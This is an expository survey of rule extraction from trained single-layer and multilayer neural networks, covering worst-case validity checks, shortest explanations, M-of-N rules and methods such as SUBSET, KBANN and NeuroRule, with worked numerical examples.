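# Extracting rules from single-layer and multilayer neural networks, and the use of interval analysis

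## Neural networks, rules, and what extraction asks for

Rule extraction translates a trained neural network into if-then statements about its behaviour. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Networks often predict new cases well, but what they have learned is stored in hundreds, thousands or far more of these numbers, and a list of them doesn't help a doctor understand why a network predicted heart disease. The doctor can, however, check and dispute a rule such as "if the patient is over 60 and has an abnormal ECG, the network predicts disease".

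Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, defined the task as producing a description that people can understand and that closely approximates the network's predictions. These aims conflict because a faithful description of a complicated function tends to be long. Craven justified extracting rules from a network, rather than learning them directly from the data, by pointing out that for some problems networks predict new cases better than rule-learning programs do.

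### Units, layers and activations

A network consists of units joined by weighted connections. Each unit has one number, its activation. The activations of the input units are the features of the case at hand, such as age or blood pressure. Every other unit gets its activation in two steps. The first is a sum over the units that feed it:

net input of unit i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼaⱼ + θᵢ

Here aⱼ is the activation of unit j, wᵢⱼ is the weight on the connection from unit j to unit i, and θᵢ is the bias, a constant for unit i. In the second step, an activation function converts the net input into the activation. A threshold function gives 1 if the net input is above zero and 0 otherwise. A sigmoid function is a smooth, S-shaped version of the threshold function. The most common sigmoid, the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−net)), maps any net input to a value between 0 and 1. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU,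 leaves a positive net input unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. None of these functions decreases as the net input grows, and several extraction methods depend on this property.

A hidden unit is one whose activation is neither an input nor an output of the network, and a hidden layer is a layer of such units. A single-layer network, or perceptron, has no hidden layer, so its inputs feed the output unit directly. A multilayer network has at least one hidden layer. Papers differ in how they count layers. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) counts layers of weights, so a perceptron has one layer. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) also counts the input units as a layer, so the same perceptron has two.

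A classifier has to convert the network's numeric output activations into a class. With two classes, it usually predicts class 1 when the output activation exceeds a threshold such as 0.5. With more classes, it usually picks the class whose output unit has the highest activation. An extracted rule describes the network together with this decision procedure.

### Rules, validity and fidelity

A rule has the form "if the input satisfies this condition, the network gives this class". A box condition gives one interval for each variable, such as "age between 60 and 80 and cholesterol above 200". An oblique condition is a linear inequality in several variables, such as x₁ + 2x₂ < 3. An M-of-N condition holds when at least M of N listed conditions are true.

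Suppose a network has three inputs, each true (1) or false (0), and gives class 1 exactly when at least two of them are true. The rule "if x₁ and x₂, then class 1" is valid because it holds for every possible input, including inputs that never occur in the data. The rule "if x₁, then class 1" is invalid because the network gives class 0 when only x₁ is true. The rule "if x₁ and x₂ and x₃, then class 1" is also valid, but it is narrower than necessary because it would remain valid without any one of its conditions. A valid rule is maximally general if removing any condition makes it invalid, as is the case for "if x₁ and x₂, then class 1".

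Coverage is the share of inputs to which a rule or a set of rules applies. "If x₁ and x₂" covers two of the eight possible inputs. Fidelity is the share of test inputs on which the extracted rules agree with the network. Accuracy is agreement with the true answers, so rules that reproduce a network's mistakes have high fidelity and lower accuracy. Even perfect fidelity does not guarantee that every rule is valid, because a counterexample may lie outside the test set. Wurm remarks that authors often use "fidelity" and "completeness" for agreement with training data rather than with the network.

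### Checking a rule, finding a rule, covering every input

According to Wurm, an ideal set of extracted rules is small, contains only correct rules, covers every input, and is produced by an efficient algorithm. No single computation achieves all of this, and much confusion about whether networks are "interpretable" comes from treating separate tasks as one.

Checking a proposed rule means deciding whether it has a counterexample. Computing one sum is enough for a single-layer network, but the problem is computationally hard in the worst case for a multilayer network.

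Finding means starting from an input and searching for a good rule that covers it, such as the valid rule with the fewest conditions. Barceló and colleagues call the conditions of such a rule a "sufficient reason". In the three-input network, the input with x₁ and x₂ true and x₃ false has the sufficient reason "x₁ and x₂". They proved that finding a shortest sufficient reason is easy for single-layer networks, but that for multilayer networks it is even harder than checking a rule, under standard assumptions.

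Covering means producing a set of valid rules that together decide every input, and here the single-layer network can lose its advantage. If the example is extended to 21 inputs, with class 1 whenever at least 11 are true, one unit with equal weights can still compute it. A valid rule for class 1 that joins its conditions with "and" and covers an input with exactly 11 true values must name all 11, because if it left one out, an input with only ten true values would also satisfy it. Each of the 352,716 inputs with exactly 11 true values therefore needs its own rule. A single M-of-N rule, "at least 11 of these 21", replaces them all, so the size of a rule set depends on the permitted form of rule as well as on the network. The single-layer network can also lose its advantage in counting. Barceló and colleagues showed that counting how many of the inputs that meet a given condition receive class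 1 is as hard for perceptrons as for multilayer networks.

### When an exact set of rules exists

A network with Boolean (true or false) inputs can always be described exactly by a finite set of rules. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible cases, and the crudest exact set has one rule for each. The difficulty is size, since twenty inputs allow 1,048,576 cases. There are even more candidate rules, because each input can appear in a condition as true, as false or not at all, which gives 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible conditions.

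An exact set of rules exists for every neural network with Boolean inputs, though it may be too long to compute or to read. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026), which develops networks that a reader can translate exactly into logical formulas, attributes an "irreducible fidelity gap" to earlier methods that extract rules after training. For Boolean inputs, that claim is too strong as a statement of principle.

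When inputs are real-valued, a finite set of valid box-shaped rules may not cover a whole class. Suppose a network has two inputs between 0 and 1 and gives class 1 when x₁ + x₂ > 1. The border between the classes is a diagonal line, while boxes have only horizontal and vertical edges. Each box in a staircase inside the class 1 region can be a valid rule, but nine boxes leave at least 5 percent of the input square undecided, 99 boxes leave at least 0.5 percent, and no finite number covers the whole region. The single oblique rule x₁ + x₂ > 1 describes class 1 exactly.

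Oblique rules suffice for any classifier built from ReLU units. Each hidden unit either has activation 0 or passes on its net input, and for any pattern of these states the network's output is a linear function of its inputs. The regions assigned to each class therefore have flat boundaries. But h hidden units allow up to 2ʰ patterns, so an exact set of rules may again be enormous. With sigmoid hidden units the border between classes can curve, and a finite set of oblique rules may then also fail to reproduce the classifier exactly.

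Wurm proved a stricter limit for networks that output a number rather than a class. If only one function that a ReLU network can compute satisfies a finite, consistent set of box, oblique and M-of-N rules, that function is constant. The proof takes a non-constant function and a small cube of inputs where the output varies and each rule's condition holds either everywhere or nowhere. Shifting inputs within the cube gives a different function that still satisfies every rule, because each new output already occurred somewhere in the cube. The theorem does not extend to classifiers, which can have the same output across a whole region.

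### What hidden units add

A single-layer network can only separate classes with a flat boundary. The standard example of a rule it cannot represent is "exactly one of the two inputs x₁ and x₂ is true". Under this rule, turning x₁ on must move the output towards class 1 when x₂ is false and away from class 1 when x₂ is true. But in a single-layer network, turning x₁ on always changes the net input by its weight w₁, which cannot be both positive and negative. An input's effect is called non-monotonic when it changes direction in this way.

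Two hidden threshold units solve the problem. Unit h₁ has weights 1 and 1 and bias −0.5, so it is on when at least one input is true. Unit h₂ has the same weights and bias −1.5, so it is on only when both inputs are true. The output unit has weight 1 from h₁, weight −1 from h₂ and bias −0.5, so it is on when h₁ is on and h₂ is off.

The same network illustrates two ways of extracting rules. Local extraction, often called decompositional, describes each unit separately: h₁ is on if x₁ or x₂ is true, h₂ is on if both are true, and the output is class 1 if h₁ is on and h₂ is off. Substituting the hidden units' rules into the output rule then describes the output in terms of the inputs. Global extraction links inputs to outputs directly, with rules such as "if x₁ is true and x₂ is false, then class 1". A global method may still use the weights to test its rules.

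"Local" and "global" have a second meaning in recent work. In *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) call an explanation local when it concerns a single input and global when it concerns the whole network. In that sense, 78 of the 81 methods in their review are global, including methods that work unit by unit. They also classify methods by how they use the network's interior, as decompositional, pedagogical (treating the network as a closed box) or eclectic (using its interior but producing rules from inputs to outputs).

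In the small example, each hidden unit has a meaning that can be stated in a few words. Trained networks often use distributed representations instead, in which a pattern of activation across many hidden units encodes one meaningful feature and each unit helps encode several. Suppose that in a diagnostic network infection corresponds to high activations in units 1, 4 and 7, and dehydration to high activations in units 4, 7 and 9. A correct rule for when unit 4 is high then describes neither condition. Craven considered this a serious weakness of local extraction, along with the fact that hidden units often take intermediate activations rather than being fully on or off.

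### From 1988 to current work

El Mekkaoui and colleagues date the first extraction method to 1988, and the 89 papers they reviewed show a surge in the 1990s, a decline, and a revival as interest in explaining networks returned. In 1988, Stephen Gallant published his work on "connectionist expert systems", and Kazumi Saito and Ryohei Nakano searched for rules in a network for medical diagnosis. Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik extracted M-of-N rules from individual units in 1993. Thrun introduced validity-interval analysis in *Extracting Rules from Networks with Distributed Representations* (1994) and tried it on a robot arm. In *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks* (2001), D'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay reported very high fidelity on textbook and practical problems. Wurm writes that, to his knowledge, nobody had attempted to verify extracted rules before him. This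 is true at most of his complexity analysis, because Gallant and Thrun had already designed procedures that accept a rule only after proving it.

Current work extracts rules from larger networks, often by changing what the rules' conditions refer to. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes NeSyFOLD, a system that extracts rules from image classifiers. The conditions in its rules are the activations of kernels, the pattern filters inside such networks. One rule classifies an image as a bedroom if the network detects a bed and a pillow but no sink. The tool in *Prophecy* (2025) can express rules in terms of which units are on or off, and has an interface to Marabou, a program that proves properties of networks.

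There are three main ways to extract rules from networks with hidden units. The first extracts rules from each unit separately and then combines them. The second proves rules about the whole network using validity intervals, which are ranges within which each unit's activation must lie. The third queries the network and fits rules to its outputs. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) does this with an evolutionary algorithm that can work even without the original training data.

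## Why rules can be computed directly from a single-layer network

A rule about a network fixes some inputs and leaves the others free. If ten binary inputs are free, 1,024 combinations satisfy the rule's condition, and any of them could be a counterexample. Checking the rule in a single-layer network doesn't require testing each combination, because one sum gives the lowest net input among them.

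### The worst-case sum

Suppose the inputs are Boolean, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and the network gives class 1 when its net input is above zero. A free input xᵢ adds either 0 or its weight wᵢ to the net input. If wᵢ is positive, the worst value for class 1 is 0, which adds nothing. If wᵢ is negative, the worst value is 1, which adds wᵢ. In both cases the lowest possible contribution is min(0, wᵢ), the smaller of 0 and the weight. A rule for class 1 is therefore valid exactly when

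(sum of wᵢvᵢ over the fixed inputs) + (sum of min(0, wᵢ) over the free inputs) + θ > 0

where vᵢ is the value that the rule requires of input i, and θ is the bias.

If this total is above zero, every input that meets the condition has a net input at least as high, so all of them get class 1. If the total is zero or below, the input that combines the fixed values with the worst free values meets the condition but gets class 0, so a failed test also supplies a counterexample.

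The test is exact because each input enters the net input once, multiplied by its own weight. An input's worst value therefore does not depend on the other inputs, so all the free inputs can take their worst values together. This is not true of the earlier network for "exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is true", where the worst value of x₁ depends on x₂.

Small changes adapt the sum to other cases. For a rule about class 0, each free input contributes max(0, wᵢ), and the total must be zero or below. A logistic output exceeds 0.5 exactly when the net input exceeds zero, so the same test applies, and a different cut-off only shifts the bias. With several classes, each with its own sigmoid output unit, class A ranks above class B when A's net input is higher. The difference between the two net inputs is again a weighted sum of the inputs, so a rule for one of K classes needs K − 1 such tests. Barceló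 and colleagues use the same sum in their proofs about perceptrons, but they also assign class 1 when the net input is exactly zero, so ">" becomes "≥".

The test assumes that every combination of free inputs can occur. Suppose three inputs represent the colours red, blue and green, with weights 2, −1 and −3, and every object has exactly one of these colours. Adding the lowest contribution of each input gives −4, which would require an object to be both blue and green. The lowest possible contribution is −3, from green alone. The test would therefore reject some valid rules, though it would never accept an invalid one. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, avoid this error by treating colour as one feature with three possible contributions and adding only the lowest. The features are then independent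 again, so the test is exact.

### A network with five inputs

Craven illustrates rule extraction with a threshold unit that has five Boolean inputs, weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and bias −9. The worst-case sum gives these results for five candidate conditions for class 1:

| Condition | Fixed inputs | Free inputs at their worst | Bias | Lowest net input | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 10 | −4 | −9 | −3 | no |
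| x₁ and x₂ and x₃ | 14 | −4 | −9 | 1 | yes |
| x₁ and x₂ and not x₅ | 10 | 0 | −9 | 1 | yes |
| x₁ and x₃ and not x₅ | 10 | 0 | −9 | 1 | yes |
| x₂ and x₃ and not x₅ | 8 | 0 | −9 | −1 | no |

The condition "x₁ and x₂" fails because x₅ may be true while x₃ is false, which gives 6 + 4 − 4 − 9 = −3. With x₃ true and x₅ false, the net input is 5. The condition therefore allows net inputs from −3 to 5, and the network gives class 1 to some of these inputs and class 0 to others. Adding "not x₅" removes the only negative contribution. The free inputs x₃ and x₄ can then add between 0 and 4 to a net input that is already 1. (Craven's thesis prints the upper bound as 6. Craven and Shavlik, in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*, give the correct 4, and the rule's validity depends only on the lower bound.)

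A short calculation shows that the three valid rules in the table are the only maximally general ones. With no input fixed, the lowest net input is −9 − 4 = −13. Fixing x₁ at true raises this minimum by 6. Fixing x₂ at true, x₃ at true or x₅ at false raises it by 4 each, and fixing x₄ has no effect because its weight is 0. The conditions in a valid rule must raise the minimum by more than 13 in total. Without x₁ the total is at most 12, so every valid rule contains x₁. The other conditions must then add more than 7, which takes two of the three that add 4, and there are three ways to choose them. The unit is therefore equivalent to "x₁, and at least two of x₂, x₃ and not x₅", which holds for 8 of the 32 possible inputs.

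### The shortest explanation of one decision

Often a user only wants to know why the network assigned one particular example to class 1. The shortest explanation is the valid rule with the fewest conditions that covers the example, and it can be found using the increases from the last calculation. Each increase is how much the lowest net input rises when the rule fixes one input at its value in the example. Adding inputs to the rule in order of increase, largest first, until the lowest net input passes zero produces the shortest explanation.

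For the input (1, 1, 1, 0, 0), the gains are 6, 4, 4, 0 and 4, and the total must exceed 13. The two largest gains add up to 10 and the three largest to 14, so the shortest explanation has three conditions. It isn't unique, because three of the gains are tied at 4. All three maximally general rules cover this input, and each is a shortest explanation of it.

Marques-Silva and colleagues use an exchange argument to prove that this greedy choice is always optimal. If a shortest explanation omits the input with the largest gain, replacing one of its inputs with that one keeps the number of conditions the same and cannot lower the total gain, so the result is also a shortest explanation. Repeating the swap produces the greedy set. Sorting is the slowest step, so the running time grows only slightly faster than the number of inputs. The proof assumes that every condition costs the same. If some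 cost more, for instance because one medical test is more expensive than another, finding the cheapest explanation becomes a version of the knapsack problem, which is hard in general.

The method works for any classifier that classifies by a weighted sum. This includes naive Bayes classifiers, which multiply one probability per feature for each class, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Marques-Silva and colleagues give the example of a classifier that predicts whether a listener is young or older from their opinions of four radio stations. One listener likes the first and third stations but not the second and fourth, and the classifier predicts "young". The gains for the four stations are 6.43, 5.90, 0.00 and 2.49, and the gains in an explanation must add up to more than 12.26. The first two add up to 12.33, so liking the first station and disliking the second guarantee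 the prediction, whatever the listener thinks of the other two.

The same ordering also helps to list every minimal explanation, or maximally general rule that covers the input. The algorithm goes through the network's inputs from largest gain to smallest and branches on whether to include each one. It stops a branch as soon as the total passes the threshold. The resulting set is minimal because the total was too low without the last condition, and every earlier condition has at least as large a gain. The algorithm also abandons a branch if adding all the remaining gains would still leave the total too low, so it never explores a part of the search that contains no answer.

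Marques-Silva and colleagues tested the algorithm on 94,174 decisions made by naive Bayes classifiers for 37 datasets, with a cap of one million explanations per decision. It took at most 12 seconds per decision. An earlier program, which must first translate the whole classifier into a decision diagram, could do so for only 9 of the 37 classifiers within two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory.

The number of explanations is a bigger obstacle than the running time. The average decision had about 29,000 minimal explanations, and some reached the cap of one million. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) describes a much smaller case, a classifier that predicts a politician's party from votes. One "Republican" prediction has 30 minimal explanations, and the two shortest contain nine votes each, so a reader still has to choose between them.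 A single short rule is a correct reason for such a decision, but it isn't the only one, and the features it omits may still have influenced the decision.

### Searching for all the rules

Describing the whole of class 1 takes more than one rule. If the rules join their conditions with "and", an exact description must include every maximally general rule. Suppose an example satisfies the conditions of one such rule and has every other input at its worst value. No other maximally general rule covers that example, because any other would have at least one condition that the example fails.

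The direct way to find these rules is to test every candidate. Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, call this approach SUBSET. It searches all subsets of a unit's incoming connections for those whose weights guarantee that the unit is on. If the search is completed, SUBSET reproduces the unit's behaviour exactly. The difficulty is the number of candidates, which is 3ⁿ for n inputs, or 243 for Craven's unit.

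The signs of the weights rule out many candidate rules. Requiring x₅ to be true can never help a rule for class 1, because x₅ has a negative weight and the worst-case sum already assumes that it is true. Each input therefore has only one useful form, which leaves 2ⁿ candidates. Craven's unit has 32, or 16 without x₄, whose weight is zero. Multilayer networks generally don't allow this reduction for rules from inputs to outputs, because the same input can raise or lower the output.

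Ordering the search by the sizes of the weights shortens it further. In Craven's unit x₁ has the largest weight, so once the search finds that "x₁" alone is invalid, it can skip every other rule with one condition. Craven cites a result by Sethi and Yoo that a search ordered in this way examines on the order of √(2n/π) × 2ⁿ/n candidates for n inputs. This number still grows exponentially, but for 20 inputs it is about 187,000, compared with 1,048,576 without the ordering.

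A better search algorithm cannot avoid this growth in every case, because the list of rules may itself be that long, as it was for the unit with 21 equal weights. A unit with bias −9.5 and 20 inputs, all with weight 1, has one maximally general rule for each choice of ten inputs, or 184,756 rules in total. Sethi and Yoo's formula gives a similar figure because it approximates the number of ways to choose half of n items.

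Saito and Nakano kept the search small by limiting the length of the rules. They set one maximum for the number of conditions that require an input to be true, and another for those that require it to be false. With at most k conditions in total, the number of candidates is

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) × 2ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs from n. For 20 inputs and at most three conditions this is 9,921, instead of the 3.5 billion without a limit. The price is that the search misses every longer rule. It would find all the rules of Craven's unit, which have three conditions each, but for the unit with 20 equal weights any limit below ten finds nothing at all.

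Saito and Nakano also considered only combinations of conditions that occur in the training data. If no training example has both x₁ and x₂ true, the search skips "x₁ and x₂" and any longer rule that contains it. The search therefore leaves out the network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, which someone checking the network for surprises may most want to know.

Their way of testing a candidate rule had a separate weakness, because it could accept a rule that was wrong. As Craven describes it, the procedure sets the inputs that the rule requires to be true to 1 and all others to 0, and checks that the network gives the class in question. It then switches on the inputs that the rule requires to be false, and accepts the rule if the network no longer gives that class. Consider a single unit with weight 3 from x₁, weight −1 from each of x₂, x₃ and x₄, and bias −2.5. The candidate is "x₁ and not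 x₂ and not x₃". With only x₁ on, the net input is 0.5, so the unit gives class 1. With x₂ and x₃ also on, it is −1.5, so the unit gives class 0 and the procedure accepts the rule. But an input with only x₁ and x₄ on also satisfies the rule, and its net input is −0.5, which gives class 0.

The worst-case sum for the same candidate is 3 − 1 − 2.5 = −0.5, so the worst-case test correctly rejects the rule. Saito and Nakano's procedure left the free input x₄ at 0 when its worst value was 1. If the limit on negative conditions is two, the search never reaches the correct rule, which also requires x₄ to be false. Computing the worst-case sum avoids the error of accepting the candidate in a single-layer network, but Saito and Nakano worked with multilayer networks, which have no such simple sum.

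### M-of-N rules and weight templates

The 184,756 rules for the unit with 20 equal weights can be written as one if the rule language allows "at least 10 of these 20 inputs are true". This M-of-N form also covers "and", which requires all N conditions, and "or", which requires one. Towell and Shavlik adopted it after noticing that the repetitive rule sets from SUBSET often contained M-of-N patterns written out at length.

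Towell and Shavlik give the example of a unit with seven inputs that is on when the weighted sum exceeds 10.9. Three of the inputs, A, C and F, have weights near 6, and the other four have weights near 1. After replacing similar weights with their averages, 6.1 and 1.1, Towell and Shavlik reduced the unit to the rule "at least 2 of A, C and F". Two large weights add up to 12.2, which is enough to turn the unit on, while one large weight and all four small ones add up to only 10.5. The four small inputs therefore can never change the outcome, and this single rule replaces SUBSET's three, one for each pair of large weights.

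M-of-N rules work best when the weights fall into a few groups, with nearly equal weights in each, but in general they need not. Craven's unit is only slightly irregular, yet no plain M-of-N rule describes it, because x₁ counts for more than the other inputs and all conditions in such a rule count equally. When several sizes of weight matter, Towell and Shavlik leave some rules as weighted sums with a threshold. Alexander and Mozer, in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, object that such numerical rules can be too detailed for people to reason about, although they expect them to be more accurate than their own symbolic rules. They seek the symbolic rule closest to a unit's weights, even if it is not exact.

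The method uses weight templates, an idea from earlier work by McMillan, to find the rule. A template is a pattern of weights that computes a particular rule. For an M-of-N rule with Boolean inputs coded as 0 and 1, the template has weight p for each input that the rule requires to be true, −p for each input that it requires to be false, and 0 for all others. Its bias is (0.5 + q − M)p, where q is the number of inputs that must be false. The net input is then p × (number of satisfied conditions − M + 0.5), which is positive exactly when at least M conditions hold.

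A unit with 10 inputs has 393,660 possible M-of-N rules, and one with 20 inputs has more than 46 billion. Alexander and Mozer avoid checking almost all of them by coding false as −1 instead of 0, which changes the template's bias to (1 + N − 2M)p. They then need at most one template for each pair of M and N, built from the N weights with the largest absolute values, keeping their signs. They consider only pairs for which the template's bias has the same sign as the unit's bias, which leaves 30 templates for 10 inputs and 110 for 20. For each template, a formula gives the p that brings it closest to the actual weights, and the closest template gives the rule.

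The template closest to a unit's weights may not give the rule that best matches its behaviour, as Craven's unit illustrates. In the −1 and 1 coding, the unit has weights 3, 2, 2, 0 and −2 and bias −4. The nearest template, at a squared distance of 3.08, stands for "x₁ and x₂ and x₃ and not x₅". The next nearest, at 3.20, stands for "at least 3 of x₁, x₂, x₃ and not x₅". The nearest rule disagrees with the unit on 6 of the 32 possible inputs, but the runner-up disagrees on only 2. Because the unit has just one layer, the worst-case sum can be used to show that the nearest rule is valid but too narrow, and that the runner-up wrongly gives class 1 when x₁ is false and the other three conditions hold.

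Alexander and Mozer also extended their templates to nested rules, in which an M-of-N expression can be part of a larger "and" or "or". Nested rules can express "x₁, and at least two of x₂, x₃ and not x₅", which describes Craven's unit exactly. This raises the number of templates from 30 to 150 for 10 inputs and from 110 to 1,250 for 20, still tiny compared with the full set of rules. A richer language makes an exact match more likely, but the rules become harder to read as the nesting grows.

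### Inputs with real values

For real-valued inputs, the check is still a single sum. A box condition gives each input an interval, and the weighted sum is smallest at the corner of the box where each input with a positive weight is at the lower end of its interval and each input with a negative weight is at the upper end. Suppose a unit gives class 1 when x₁ + x₂ > 1, with both inputs between 0 and 1. Under the condition "x₁ at least 0.6 and x₂ at least 0.5", the sum is smallest at (0.6, 0.5), where it is 1.1. This exceeds 1, so the rule is valid.

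Marques-Silva and colleagues extend the greedy method in the same way. The rule limits an input only in the harmful direction instead of fixing its exact value, so an input of 0.9 with a positive weight gives the condition "at least 0.9". For the input (0.9, 0.4), the shortest rule for the same unit is "x₁ at least 0.9 and x₂ at least 0.4". No valid rule of this kind has fewer conditions, but some cover more inputs. The sum at the worst corner is 1.3, which is 0.3 more than needed, so the limits can be lower. For example, "x₁ at least 0.7 and x₂ at least 0.4" is also valid.

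There is no single best way to divide that spare amount between the inputs. For every number t between 0 and 1, the rule "x₁ at least t and x₂ above 1 − t" is valid, and widening either interval downwards makes it invalid. So there are infinitely many widest boxes, none of which contains another. They are the possible steps of the earlier staircase, which no finite number of boxes can complete.

The boxes suffice only if the border runs parallel to an axis, as it does when only one input has a non-zero weight. Otherwise an exact description needs the oblique rule, which is the unit's weighted sum. With fifty inputs and fifty different weights, this rule gives the reader the same list of numbers that rule extraction was meant to replace.

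## First approach: extract rules from each hidden unit separately

Each hidden or output unit, taken on its own, is a single-layer network. Local extraction can therefore apply single-layer methods, such as the worst-case sum, to each unit and then substitute the resulting rules into one another until the conditions involve only the network's inputs.

Extracting rules from each hidden unit can also make the description much shorter. Suppose a network has eight Boolean inputs and gives class 1 when an odd number of them are true. Changing any one input changes the class, so a valid rule must specify all eight, and an exact description in terms of the inputs needs 128 rules. A network with several hidden layers can compare the inputs in pairs, compare the four results in pairs, and then compare the last two. Each of these seven comparisons has the form "exactly one of these two is true" and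 takes two rules, so fourteen short rules describe the whole computation, but only if they can refer to the intermediate results.

### M-of-N rules from networks with named units

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, worked with networks whose hidden units have a meaning from the start. Their program KBANN converts an existing, imperfect set of rules into a network, with a unit for each conclusion and a large weight for each condition. It also adds connections with small weights, so that training can bring in conditions that the original rules lacked. After training, the extraction method turns the network back into rules in six steps:

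1. Group similar weights. For each unit, the method keeps merging the two closest groups of incoming weights until no two groups are closer than 0.25.
2. Replace each weight with the average of its group.
3. Drop groups without effect. An arithmetical test finds groups that can never carry the sum across the unit's threshold. A second test runs through the training examples and drops any group whose removal never changes whether the unit is on.
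4. Re-fit the biases. The first three steps alter when a unit turns on, so the method trains the biases again with the weights held fixed. It also makes the activation function steeper, so that units behave more like switches.
5. Write each unit as one rule that compares a weighted count of true conditions with a threshold.
6. Remove the weights from the rule where possible.

In one example, the fifth step gives a rule that holds when 5.1 × (number true among B, C, D and E) + 3.5 × (number true among X, Y and Z) exceeds 10. Two conditions from the first group are enough (10.2), as are one from the first and two from the second (12.1), or all three from the second (10.5). The sixth step therefore replaces the weighted rule with three M-of-N rules. If the replacement would take more than five rules, the method keeps the weighted one. Its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number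 of connections per unit, while that of SUBSET, the exhaustive search, grows exponentially.

Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two problems from molecular biology. The first was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. They had 106 sequences of 57 nucleotides, half of them promoters, and a set of rules from the biological literature that was too strict to recognise any of the promoters. The second was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a gene that the cell keeps and the parts it cuts out. They used 1,000 sequences and 21 textbook rules, which classified 61 percent of the sequences correctly.

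On new promoter sequences, the extracted M-of-N rules were about as accurate as the network. They were significantly more accurate than the rules from SUBSET and from three programs that learn or revise rules without a network. On splice junctions, the M-of-N rules again matched the network, but so did two of the other programs, including C4.5, which learns decision trees directly from data. The M-of-N rules' advantage on promoters may arise partly because, as Towell and Shavlik point out, a promoter works if enough of several possible chemical bonds form, which is itself an M-of-N condition.

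On the training sequences, the M-of-N rules had a fidelity of 99 percent for promoters and 93 percent for splice junctions, compared with 87 and 86 percent for SUBSET. But when the network misclassified a sequence, the M-of-N rules gave the same wrong answer only 10 percent of the time for promoters and 31 percent for splice junctions, so someone reading the rules to find the network's mistakes would miss most of them. The 99 percent figure for promoters cannot be quite right, because it is higher than both the 98 percent agreement when the network was correct and the 10 percent when it was wrong.

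Towell and Shavlik regard this difference as a benefit, because grouping and dropping weights removes accidental patterns that the network picked up from its training data. They found support for this in an artificial problem with 432 possible examples and known correct rules. They built networks from deliberately damaged versions of those rules, trained them on increasingly large samples, and recorded how many training examples each network and its extracted rules needed to classify all 432 examples correctly. In all but one of the variants they plotted, the M-of-N rules needed fewer training examples than the network. This result is more encouraging for a user who wants accurate rules than for one who wants to know what the network does.

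SUBSET produced 322 rules for promoters and 364 for splice junctions, whereas the M-of-N method described a promoter network with about 3,000 connections in nine rules. One of the nine requires two regions, minus-10 and minus-35, named after their positions, and four rules describe each region. One minus-35 rule, for example, requires at least three of five named nucleotides. Five of the nine rules are still weighted sums, so a reader has to do some arithmetic to apply them.

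The nine rules are readable partly because they keep the names of the two regions. Substituting the region rules into the promoter rule would produce 16 combinations and remove the terms that biologists use. The names are available only because the network began as a set of rules; hidden units in a network trained from random weights have no names. The names also stay correct only if training leaves the meaning of each unit roughly unchanged. Towell and Shavlik found that it usually did, but they list the need for a network that began as rules as a limitation of their method.

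### Pruning the network and sorting its hidden activations

*NeuroRule* (Lu, Setiono and Liu, 1995) started from an ordinary network with random initial weights and removed most of the connections to make the hidden units simple enough to describe. (A different system from 2026, also called NeuroRule, uses an evolutionary algorithm.)

Lu and colleagues' main example has 1,000 artificial records of people, with nine attributes such as salary, age and house value. A person belongs to Group A if they are under 40 and earn 50,000 to 100,000, if they are between 40 and 60 and earn 75,000 to 125,000, or if they are 60 or older and earn 25,000 to 75,000. They divided the numerical attributes into ranges, which gave 86 binary inputs, and trained a network with four hidden units. Training penalised large weights, so unimportant weights shrank towards zero.

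The pruning step removes connections with little influence on the output, retrains the network, and repeats this until removing more would lower accuracy below 90 percent. It reduced the network from 386 connections to 17, leaving three hidden units and seven inputs. (The layout described in the paper gives 356 connections at the start, including the hidden units' bias connections.) The smaller network still classified 96.3 percent of the training records correctly.

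Hidden activations in this network can take any value between −1 and 1. Lu and colleagues grouped the activations that occurred in the training data and replaced each one with the average of its group. If this lowers the network's accuracy too much, the method repeats the step with narrower groups. The three hidden units ended up with three, two and three possible values, which makes 18 combinations. Lu and colleagues ran each combination through the output units and found that five give Group A. Three rules cover those five, and other rules describe which inputs produce each hidden value.

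Substituting the second set into the first gives 14 combinations. Nine are eliminated, mostly because their conditions contradict one another or a broader rule already covers them. One of the five rules that Lu and colleagues list can never apply, because it requires the input for "60 or older" to be 1 and the input for "40 or older" to be 0. The other four, with Group B as the default, are equivalent to the original definition of Group A. C4.5rules, which derives rules from a decision tree, produced 18 rules for the same data.

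The results were less exact on harder problems. For a definition that also involved education, the method produced five rules. On 10,000 new records, two were always right and the other three were right for 78 to 92 percent of the records they covered. Lu and colleagues also compared the pruned networks with C4.5 on eight definitions. On new records, C4.5 was more accurate for four definitions, less accurate for three and equal for one. This comparison does not support their claim that extracted rules usually make fewer errors than decision-tree methods, particularly since it tested the networks, not the rules.

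The rules for Group A show that substitution can exactly recover a correct definition when each hidden unit depends on only a few inputs. But the rules describe the network with 17 connections, and Lu and colleagues did not measure how often that network agrees with the one they started from. Towell and Shavlik's method raises the same question on a smaller scale, because it re-fits the biases. A bank that already uses the original network needs rules for that network.

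### When hidden units are only partly on

The M-of-N method treats every unit as either fully on, with activation 1, or off, with activation 0. Suppose an output unit turns on when h₁ + h₂ > 1.3, and both hidden activations are 0.6 for some input. Their sum is 1.2, so the output unit stays off. Both activations round to 1, which makes the sum 2, so the extracted rule wrongly predicts that the output unit is on. If the threshold were 0.8 and both activations were 0.45, the output unit would be on, but the rule would wrongly predict that it is off because both activations round to 0.

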